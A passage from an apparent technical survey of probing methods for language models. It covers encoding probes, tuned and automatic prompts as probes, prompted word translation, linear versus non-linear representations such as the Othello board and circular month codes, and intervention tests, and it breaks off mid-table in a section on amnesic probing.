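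Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the vectors are related to the property. That seems the right approach, provided that researchers state the hypothesis in their conclusion. For example, others can check the claim that "an affine map extracts 36% of the bits that this network extracts from 2,000 pairs", but not the claim that "most of the information is non-linear", because it omits the comparison.

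### Predicting the vectors from the property

Scores for different properties also aren't comparable. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged equally over the possible labels. This doesn't mean that the speaker's identity is more prominent in the model's vectors than the speech sound, because the tasks have different labels and may not be equally hard.

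Their "encoding probe" works in the opposite direction:

1. Describe each token or short stretch of sound by several sets of features, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its grammar.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from all the features, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Measure the share of the variance in unseen hidden states that the regression fails to explain.
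4. Leave out one set of features, fit the regression again, and record how much the unexplained share rises.

Each rise in explained variance is a share of the same total, so the researcher can compare properties. The procedure also controls for correlated properties, since it counts only the variance that a feature set explains and the others can't. Conditional probing does this for one baseline, and the encoding probe does it for several feature sets at once.

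Predicting features from a model's vectors can give very different results from predicting the vectors from the features. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of wav2vec2 to recognise speakers. A linear classifier could still recover speech sounds from its top layers at well above the baseline rate, but those sounds accounted for very little of the variation in the vectors. Leaving the phonetic features out of a regression that predicted the vectors hardly changed the share of variation left unexplained, while leaving out the speaker raised that share almost to one.

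In BERT, leaving out the word features did more damage than leaving out the grammar features, but both mattered. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond what the words explain. However, their word features were fastText vectors of only 100 numbers, and a linear classifier given these vectors identified the part of speech just 62.8% of the time. Some of the effect attributed to grammar may therefore come from information about individual words that the vectors miss.

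The measured contribution of a property also depends on how many features represent it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word features for wav2vec2 from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as their acoustic features, the contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original value. They advise caution in ranking different properties and put more trust in comparing one property across models. Their regression is linear, so it can miss non-linear relationships, as a linear classifier can.

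An encoding probe could test the assumption behind the shift method by using regression to predict a word's vector as the sum of one vector for its language and one for its meaning. The researcher would test the regression on held-out words, predicting the vector for "nez", for example, from other French words and from the words for "nose" in other languages. If much of the variation in the held-out vectors remained unexplained, that wouldn't prove that the model stores translations non-linearly, because spelling, word frequency or noise could account for it. If little remained unexplained, the assumption would be sound, and the shift method's low score would have some other cause, such as the step that turns a vector back into a word.

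## When the prompt is the probe

The template that Gonen and colleagues used has no trained parts, but they chose its wording, and that choice can carry information. Other researchers search for prompts automatically or train them, and such a prompt can learn part of a task, much as a trained probe can.

### From one sentence to thousands of numbers

A sentence fixed in advance carries no information about the test words, though it may still favour some answers over others. Picking the best of seven wordings adds at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the researcher picks among K wordings using the n test words themselves, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of at most

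√(ln K / 2n)

provided that the test words are independent of each other. For seven wordings and 2,851 pairs, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the choice can't explain a score of 44.9%. For the 42 Korean pairs alone, the limit would be 15 points.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, automated the choice. They add the same few "trigger" tokens to every input and search for the best ones on labelled examples:

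1. Set every trigger to the mask symbol.
2. Take one trigger and compute the gradient of the correct answers' log-probability with respect to that trigger's input vector. The dot product of this gradient with another token's vector estimates how much swapping in that token would help.
3. Run the model with each of the most promising tokens and keep the best.
4. Repeat, then return the prompt that does best on separate development examples.

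For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the search produced prompts such as "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." With the words after "a real joy." added to each test sentence, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible hand-written prompt. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%.

Shin and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" and contrast it with probing classifiers, whose learned parameters can produce false positives. But five trigger tokens from a vocabulary of about 29,000 can carry 5 × 14.8 = 74 bits. Naming one answer takes at most 14.8 bits, so the triggers can hold more than enough information to point the model towards the most common answer. For the film reviews, Shin and colleagues also trained a classifier to select which output words count as positive or negative.

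A prompt can consist of adjustable vectors instead of words. Five vectors of 768 numbers each have 3,840 parameters in total, about a ninth as many as the linear part-of-speech probe described earlier. Worked examples in a prompt need no training, but each contains a correct answer that the model can copy or generalise from. If the researcher looks up suitable examples for every test word, the whole dictionary they come from becomes part of the probe.

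### Facts that a prompt can guess

A prompt tuned on separate data can't store the test answers, but it can pick up regularities that the tuning and test data share. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured how much this matters in probes for facts. It used LAMA, a benchmark of 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each answer is a single token, and each relation has a hand-written template, such as "Dante was born in ___."

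The hand-written templates drew 31.1% of the facts from BERT. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised this to 39.6% by collecting and paraphrasing prompts and combining their answers. AutoPrompt reached 42.2% with a single prompt per relation when Zhong and colleagues re-ran it. They then replaced the words with vectors v₁ to vₘ, left BERT unchanged, and adjusted the vectors to minimise

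−(1/|D|) Σ log P(object | subject, v₁, …, vₘ)

over a set D of 800 training facts per relation, none of them in the benchmark. Five vectors with random starting values reached 47.6%. Vectors that started from the words of the hand-written templates reached 48.6%.

BERT may not know 6.4 percentage points more facts than AutoPrompt found, because Zhong and colleagues showed that test answers can often be guessed from patterns in the training facts, even though knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help anyone work out John Donne's. In the continent relation, for instance, the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time. Without any language model, always giving the most common training answer scores 17.3% over the whole benchmark, and a simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. The classifier learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names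 belong to FIFA.

To test whether tuned prompts use these regularities, they tuned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. These are the percentages of correct answers on a slightly smaller set of facts.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 30.6 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| Tuned vectors | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| Training all of BERT's weights | 51.9 | 19.8 |

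A random network encodes no facts, so the 19.9% must come from the training data. Almost all of it comes from always predicting the most common answer. We can't subtract it from 50.8% to find out how many facts BERT encodes, because BERT may also encode some of the facts that are easy to guess.

AutoPrompt's score of zero on BERT with random weights is misleading. With the trained BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", which follows a person's name, produced "bishop" for everyone in the test set. The search could find such prompts only for a trained model, so the random-weights control missed what they had learned.

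Even natural wording can have this effect. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time when the prompt was "has the position of ___" and 50.9% of the time when it was "has the position of a ___", a paraphrase selected using training data. "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the simple classifier got it right, or if BERT did after they randomised either its input vectors or all its weights and retrained it on the training facts.

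| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Tuned vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Nearly two thirds of the tuned vectors' gain over the hand-written templates, weighted by the number of facts, comes from easy facts. The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is better evidence that tuning draws more knowledge out of BERT. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, suggests that this may happen because better prompts are closer to the text on which the model was trained.

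The hard set still contains some guessable facts. It includes 700 of the 702 questions about the capital of a place. When Zhong and colleagues randomised only BERT's input vectors, which removes its information about particular names, it still answered 11.8% of these questions correctly with tuned prompts, or about 83. Many of these answers probably came from copying, since the benchmark includes facts such as "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo."

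Translation resembles the capitals more than the continents, because almost every word has a different answer. In the two capital relations, always giving the most common answer is right only 0.2% of the time, and the hand-written templates did best, with 68.0% against 59.6% for the tuned vectors. A tuned translation prompt would gain little from favoring a common answer, but it could learn to copy words spelled the same in both languages.

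### A prompt that learned random tags

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) applied the idea to grammar, using the smallest GPT-2. The input was a sentence, a separator and the word to be tagged, and GPT-2 had to predict the next token from a set of new symbols, one for each part of speech. Each symbol had a fixed random vector. Hand-written instructions worked badly, so the researchers trained a prefix of 200 vectors and left GPT-2's weights unchanged.

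They describe this as "model-free" probing. But even with only one vector of 768 numbers at each of its 200 positions, the prefix would have 153,600 adjustable numbers, over four times as many as the linear part-of-speech probe. The true total is higher because this kind of prefix feeds vectors into every layer.

They compared the prefix with two ordinary probes on real tags and on a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag. They ran each test on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The scores are percentages.

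| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

The two controls give conflicting evidence about how much the prefix learns by itself. On the copy of the model with random weights, the prefix is barely more accurate than giving every word the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself. But on the control task with the trained model, it does better than either probe, so it has the lowest selectivity of the three.

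Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that the control task is the less reliable of the two. The prefix's control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when they randomised GPT-2's weights, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results agree, since their linear probe's control accuracy varied by about ten points between layers.

This is right, but it doesn't show that the prefix learns little. GPT-2 had never seen the random tags, so the prefix must have learned which words go with which tags from its own training data. (It needn't have learned most of the vocabulary, because a few common words make up much of any text.) When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix had no working model to steer. That control therefore shows how little a prefix can learn without GPT-2's help, but we need to know how much it can learn when GPT-2 is trained. AutoPrompt likewise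 scored zero on the random network and produced learned guesses on the trained one.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan accept that their method has parameters and that the prefix learns at least the most common label. They suggest that the prefix may act like a set of small modules inserted into the layers, which work well with a trained model's hidden states and badly with noise.

The choice of method also changed where in GPT-2 they located each property. They removed the third of the attention heads least useful to the prefix and averaged the layer numbers of the rest. By this measure, parts of speech were higher in the model than the other four properties they tested. The network probe, which learns a weight for each layer, placed parts of speech lowest.

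### Word translation in later models

Prompted translation improved greatly after 2020. Li, Korhonen and Vulić tested 18 models that can write an answer of several tokens instead of filling a single slot, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wrote 102 templates, chose the best one for each model on German–French, and used it for all other language pairs.

The table gives average precision at 1 over the 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian. VecMap fits linear maps between fastText vectors, and ContrastiveBLI adds vectors from multilingual BERT. LLaMA-13B was the best of the 18 models. Its prompts contained five worked examples whenever a dictionary was available.

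| Method | No dictionary | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VecMap | 46.6 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| ContrastiveBLI | – | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, random examples | 48.7 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| LLaMA-13B, similar words as examples | 48.7 | 57.9 | 60.2 |

(Without a dictionary there are no examples, so the two LLaMA rows start from the same score.)

With the larger dictionary, examples raised LLaMA's score by 11.5 points, and random examples account for 8.1 of those points. Five random word pairs contain almost no information about how to translate another word, so most of the improvement must come from making the task clearer, and the score with the plain prompt had understated what LLaMA could translate.

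The other 3.4 points come from choosing examples whose source words are similar to the test word, and here the dictionary does help with the answer. For the Croatian word for "lizard", the examples were five other animals, which may have narrowed the choice. From Italian to English, adding examples corrected 272 of LLaMA's translations but made it get 87 words wrong that it had got right without them. Some of these new errors seem to be words copied from the examples.

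The ranking changes for languages with less text. Between Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian, with 1,000 pairs, ContrastiveBLI scored 43.4% and LLaMA 40.7%.

In ProMap, El Mekki and colleagues adjust the model's weights as well as prompting it. After training on a single English–French word pair, the model correctly translated an average of 20.7% of the test words over 25 runs, while VecMap scored zero with fewer than 256 pairs. The results were unstable. For German–Italian, accuracy fell from 29.4% with five pairs to 18.7% with 16. After fine-tuning, the wording of the template made little difference. ProMap was most accurate when it re-ranked ten candidates from a mapping method, averaging 52.9% over 15 language pairs, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier system.

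Chang and Bafna (*ChiKhaPo*, 2025) extended prompted word translation to 2,746 languages. They gave six open models (2 to 13 billion parameters) requests such as "Translate the following text from Malay to English: ujan." Scores were much lower for languages with few Wikipedia articles, and they correlated strongly with the quality of the models' sentence translations (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it).

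The models were better at translating into English than out of it, which Chang and Bafna interpret as a sign that the models understand more words than they can produce. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Chang and Bafna accepted synonyms only for English answers. They had no comparable synonym lists for most of the other languages.

These results are weaker evidence on the 2020 question than their size suggests. Nobody trained multilingual BERT to translate, but developers now often include translation in fine-tuning, so a correct answer may reflect that training. Training on translation doesn't always help, however. In the study by Li, Korhonen and Vulić, mT0 was the only model trained on sentence translation, yet it scored 38.1% with 5,000 pairs, compared with 52.8% for mT5, the model it was built from.

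### When a template fails

To answer correctly, a model has to recognise the task, find the translation and produce it in a form the researcher counts as correct. A failure at any of these steps looks the same in the score.

LAMA's hand-written template for citizenship, "X is ___ citizen", shows how this can happen. BERT got none of the 966 answers right with that template, but got 41.5% right with "X is a citizen of ___". For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT completed the first template with "Danish". Even "Norwegian" would have counted as an error, because the benchmark's answers are names of countries.

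One failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the translations. Three of the seven wordings in the 2020 study failed completely, although the model could translate many of the words. Suppose that a reasonable wording fails with probability 3/7 when the model has the translations, and always fails when it doesn't. One failure then multiplies the odds that the translations are absent by 7/3, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 70%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only seven wordings. A second failure adds even less evidence if the two wordings are similar.

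The problem remains with an automatic search, which can miss good prompts that a person would think of, as it did for capitals. A failure is more informative if the same wording works for other languages and worked examples don't help.

### A procedure for translation templates

1. **Choose the wording on separate words,** ideally from a language pair that the final average leaves out.
2. **Report every wording.** The spread between them shows how far the result depends on phrasing. The number of wordings tried also allows readers to work out how much the best score could owe to selection.
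3. **Measure the prior.** Run the template with an empty slot or a nonsense word in place of "nose" and record how highly the model ranks each correct French word anyway. Nonsense words may split into several tokens, so also check how often "nez" appears when the source word is "dog". This matters most further down the ranking. If the 429 French answers are all different, a model that ignored the source word and always gave the same ranking could be right for only 0.2% of them at rank 1, but for up to 23% at rank 100. For the 42 Korean pairs, it could reach 100%.
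4. **Run the template on a copy with random weights.** A fixed sentence should score at chance, so a higher score points to a mistake in the set-up. If any part of the prompt is tuned, tune it again for the random copy. Then tune it on shuffled translation pairs with the trained model, and record its accuracy on those pairs, because the random copy can hide what a prompt is able to learn.
5. **Keep example pairs and test pairs apart in both languages.** Otherwise the model can translate a test word by copying. Count how often its answer is one of the words in the examples.
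6. **State what counts as correct.** In its translation experiments, which also use five worked pairs, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) accepts any output that contains the expected word or is contained in it. This allows for extra text around the answer, but it also accepts a fragment of the right word.

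## When a linear probe misses what is there

There is a reason besides capacity to prefer linear probes. Both parts of a transformer layer begin by multiplying hidden states by matrices, so the next layer can pick out in a single step any property that a linear function can recover. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that this may be why networks represent properties linearly, since each unit in the next layer can extract its own selection of them.

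This argument makes a linear probe's success more interesting, because success means the model can easily access the property. It helps much less in interpreting a failure.

### What the next layer can use

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn the argument into a theorem about transformers in which each layer adds its output to the hidden state, attention carries information between positions through fixed matrices, and the word scores are a linear function of the final hidden state. They call the matrices in attention and at the output "linear interfaces", and prove that any property decoded through one lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

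Suppose the linear function w · h recovers the property from the hidden state h. If two contexts have the same value of the property, they have the same w · h, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. In every context, the function uses only the component of h along w.

The theorem applies only to what Saurez and colleagues call "communicable" properties, which by definition a linear function can recover, so it doesn't rule out that the model uses other properties. For example, the feed-forward part can compute an exclusive-or that every linear probe misses. Attention weights depend on products of two hidden states, and Saurez and colleagues accept that properties used through non-linear gating, such as these weights, may be exceptions.

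One of their own experiments was a clear exception. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with a small neural network. In some runs, the network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time. The network was using information that the probe mostly could not extract. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe worked. In an ordinary transformer, the final hidden state goes only to a linear output step (apart from rescaling), but every earlier hidden state also feeds non-linear steps, so the argument from linear interfaces is strongest for the final hidden state.

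### The Othello board

Othello is a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Given only the list of moves, it learned to continue new games with a legal move 99.99% of the time. They then trained probes to read from the transformer's hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty.

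Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of the squares at every layer, only slightly better than the 26.7% they misclassified on an untrained copy of the model. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained copy, so they probably weren't computing the board state by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

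Nanda and colleagues used the same trained model but relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer, including their figures for the older probes.

| Probe | Labels | Squares wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
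| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

(Their table also gives the "mine" and "yours" probe 90.9% accuracy before the first layer. The vectors there contain only the latest move and its position, so that row is probably shifted by one layer.)

The relation between the two sets of labels explains the failure. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

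c = m × p

Multiplying two signs is the same operation as exclusive-or. If the hidden state holds m and p along separate directions, a linear probe can read both but can't compute the colour. It can still tell which squares are empty. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identifies all of those and guesses the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time. The linear probe for colours reached 75.0% accuracy.

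Linear probes for black and white would have worked if the researchers had trained one on Black's turns and another on White's, because p is constant within each group. Similarly, translation into several languages may need a separate linear map for each. When a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, it is worth splitting the data by another variable, such as whose turn it is, and fitting a linear probe to each part. If these probes succeed, the property is linearly decodable once that variable is fixed.

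This only helps if the researcher thinks of the right variable. Nanda and colleagues also point out that no set of labels is natural in itself. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit holding the square of the distance between two objects, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

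Both studies confirmed by intervention that the model uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until their non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention lowered the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which lowered the average from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc lowered it from 2.73 to 0.02.

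The first intervention worked even though the model didn't need a non-linear encoding of the board. An intervention guided by a non-linear probe can therefore show that a model uses a property without showing that the model stores it non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn, as expected if the model computes "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with these labels succeed even on a single-layer version of the model. But the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get every square right. Changing the board representation still changed the model's moves late in the game, so the model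 may be using it alongside some simpler method.

### A linear approximation taken from the model

A researcher can look for a linear pattern without choosing labels or training a probe, by deriving a linear function from the model's own computation, as Hernandez and colleagues did with GPT-J. F is again the model's function from the subject's hidden state s to the late hidden state that predicts the answer, and W is its Jacobian. Near one particular subject s₀, calculus gives

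F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

If F were exactly affine, W would be the same for every subject and the approximation would be perfect everywhere. Averaging over several subjects gives one affine function for the whole relation.

This approximation can go wrong even when the subject is a single number. Let F(s) = s², and use the subjects s = 1 and s = 3. The slopes W there are 2 and 6, which average to 4. The constants F(s) − Ws are 1 − 2 = −1 and 9 − 18 = −9, which average to −5. The approximation is therefore 4s − 5. At s = 2 it gives 3, where the true value is 4, and at s = 6 it gives 19, where the true value is 36.

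The averaged function worked well for about half of the relations. It matched GPT-J's answers 92–93% of the time for superlatives of adjectives, 84–87% for capitals of countries and 41–46% for people's occupations, depending on the wording of the prompt. It did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The paper suggests that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

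They also tested whether the function describes something the model uses. To change the answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", they took the late hidden state o′ from a guitarist and calculated the change to make to Davis's hidden state:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that leaves out the directions in which W has little effect. With this change, GPT-J gave the new answer in 81% of cases on average across the relations, while the affine function matched the model's answers 59% of the time. An edit only has to move the hidden state far enough in the right direction, so it can succeed even if the affine function is too inaccurate to predict the answer. Xia found that W alone does nearly as well as the full affine function for some relations between word forms, but didn't test edits.

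In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The affine function matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then tried to predict such scores without using the relation. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applied them to each subject, and recorded how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the affine function's scores.

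Rohweder and colleagues infer that linear decodability depends largely on what is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, and less on the relation. For example, the capital may be prominent in a country's hidden state, but the father's name is rarely prominent in a person's. The evidence is correlational, and the correlation was as low as 0.43 in one of the six other models they tested. In two of those models, applying the output embeddings directly to the subject's hidden state predicted the scores better than the Jacobians did.

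They also show that matching the model's answer can be too easy. Like Hernandez and colleagues, they compared only the first token. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a function that always produced "University" would match more than half the time. A high score on such a relation is therefore weak evidence that a linear function can recover the fact.

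### Applying it to "the French word for"

None of the 47 relations is word translation, but the method could be applied to it directly:

1. Choose eight English words that the model translates correctly after "The French word for", and put the other seven pairs in each prompt as examples.
2. For each word, record the hidden state s at its last token in some middle layer and the late hidden state that predicts the French word.
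3. Compute W and the constant for each word and average them.
4. Take new English words in sentences that don't mention French, apply the averaged function to their hidden states, and turn the results into words with the output embeddings.
5. Count how often the top word matches the model's own answer to the full prompt, including its mistakes.
6. Use W† to change the hidden state of "nose" so that the model should answer "chien", the French for "dog", and check whether it does.

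The neutral sentences in step 4 should do little harm, because Hernandez and colleagues found that functions computed from prompts with examples worked about as well on hidden states from prompts containing only the subject.

The method would also ease the shortage of single-token word pairs. With vectors of 768 numbers, each pair gives 768 target values for fitting a map, while the Jacobian at a single word gives 589,824 numbers. But those numbers describe only how F responds to small changes around that word. For distant words, the approximation may be as inaccurate as 4s − 5 was at s = 6.

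Translation's score is hard to predict, but it would probably fall between those of two kinds of relation. Relations with many possible answers did badly, and almost every English word has a different French equivalent. Superlatives did very well despite having nearly one answer per adjective, but a superlative is a form of the adjective itself. If the function matched most answers on unseen words, the translations would be linearly decodable from that layer. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a map fitted on many word pairs might still succeed.

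Another experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests what each of the function's two parts might do. They combined the constant from the capital-city relation with the linear part from the largest-city relation, for 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original function did, and the constant alone gave none. The constant therefore seems to select the relation, while the linear part supplies the country. If translation worked in the same way, the constant, which is all the shift method has, would select French, and the linear part would carry the meaning of "nose".

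### Days and months on a circle

Some properties don't fit along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) gave the open models Mistral and Llama prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". At many layers, the hidden states of the days or months formed a circle, in calendar order, when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most.

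A linear classifier wouldn't miss this. Place month k at the angle θₖ = 30k degrees and give each month the score

x cos θₖ + y sin θₖ

for a point (x, y) on the circle. The score is highest for the correct month, so a linear probe with twelve labels is right every time. What fails is a linear function that predicts the month's number, because December and January are neighbours on the circle but 11 apart in number. The best such function explains only 63% of the variance. As in Othello, the result depends on the labels.

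Adding a fixed number of months is also linear, since it rotates the circle by a fixed angle. It stops being linear when the number added also varies, because the rotated coordinates contain products such as cos α cos β, where α is the month's angle and β is the angle for the number added.

Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and reported that the models use them to answer the questions. GPT-2 also has the circles but gets the questions wrong, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

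*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) disputes that the calculation is a rotation. A rotation would be just as accurate when the answer passes December. But Llama-3.1-8B was right every time when the month's number plus the number of months added came to 12 or less, and only 55.0% of the time when the total was higher. The paper proposes that Llama uses base-10 addition instead. The accuracy pattern is good evidence against a model that only rotates, but it is compatible with one that adds ordinary numbers and uses the circle at some other step, such as representing the starting month.

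### Codes based on magnitude

A linear probe can fail more completely when a network stores items in order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that if a network represents the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a sum of one vector per number, the network can't distinguish that sequence from 2, 7, 1. One solution is to give each position its own set of directions, which a linear probe can then read separately.

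A network can also encode order by giving each position its own scale. For example, if each of three tokens has its own coordinate, the network can multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence b, a, c then becomes (0.1, 1, 0.01), with the coordinates in the order a, b, c. A linear probe can find the first token because that token has the largest coordinate. If all six orders occur, no linear probe can always find the second. By symmetry, if some linear probe could always find it, a probe that treats the three tokens alike could too, but such a probe can only pick out the largest or smallest coordinate. A non-linear procedure can find the first token, subtract it, and look for the largest remaining coordinate.

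In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a code of this kind in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. They estimated the scale for each position and used it to replace individual tokens in the hidden state. These interventions indicated that the smallest networks relied on magnitude alone, while larger ones also had linear representations.

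Zhang and McCoy's results are consistent with that. They trained recurrent networks with 256 hidden units to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They built artificial hidden states in which each combination of number and position contributes a fixed vector. When they substituted these for the real ones, the networks produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. Network size may therefore affect whether a linear probe works, although the two studies also differ in their tasks and training.

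### A non-linear probe for sentence structure

A probe can also be non-linear without having more parameters. In the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, a matrix B transforms the hidden states so that the squared distance between two words,

d² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the dot products behind this distance with a kernel, a function that acts as a dot product in some other, often much larger, space. They kept the number of parameters the same. A radial kernel, which depends only on the distance between two points, did significantly better than the linear version in all six languages they tested. They concluded that the model encodes at least part of its knowledge of syntax non-linearly.

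That conclusion may be too strong. If B is applied inside the kernel, which would keep the number of parameters the same, the new squared distance is

2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the kernel. This always rises when d² rises. For any given B, the two probes therefore rank all the pairs of words in the same order, and an algorithm that builds a tree by joining the closest words gives the same tree for both. The improvement would then come from training, which can arrive at a different B because the new distance levels off for words that are far apart. Some matrix B would let the linear probe recover the same trees, even if the linear probe's own training doesn't find it. White and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so their results also leave open whether the model uses these distances.

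## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

If a linear probe recovers a property, the next layer could read it in one step, but this doesn't show that any later layer does. A network can encode a property that its task never requires, and a probe will find it just as easily.

### Decoding a property that can't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, from a collection of 392,702, in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because the tense was always the same, knowing it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with singular subjects and with singular objects.

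They then trained a probe with 200 hidden units to read each property from the networks' sentence vectors, using different words for training and testing. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results, in percent, for a network that averages an LSTM's hidden states.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
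| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across the four network designs they tried, making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points and sometimes raised it.

Much of the probe's accuracy came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. For networks trained on all the sentence pairs, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, the probe did about as well whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

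The filter covered only main verbs, so tense could still have mattered elsewhere in a sentence. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the *c*, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information because training doesn't remove it.

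To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the property inside the model and observe the output. Removing the property gives the weakest evidence, because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse. Replacing one value with another is a stricter test, because the model's answer has to change to the one that matches the new value. A researcher can also add a vector to the model's activations and see whether the model starts a behaviour it wasn't prompted to produce.

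### Removing the property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states, then had BERT predict the words from what remained. The removal method was iterative nullspace projection, which Gonen and colleagues later applied to languages.

They added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, and the other gives the removed labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the output step. If accuracy recovers in the second control, losing that one property is enough to explain the damage.

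For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before any removal. The last three columns also give percentages, or differences in percentage points.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right: random removal | Words right: property removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | −5.3 |
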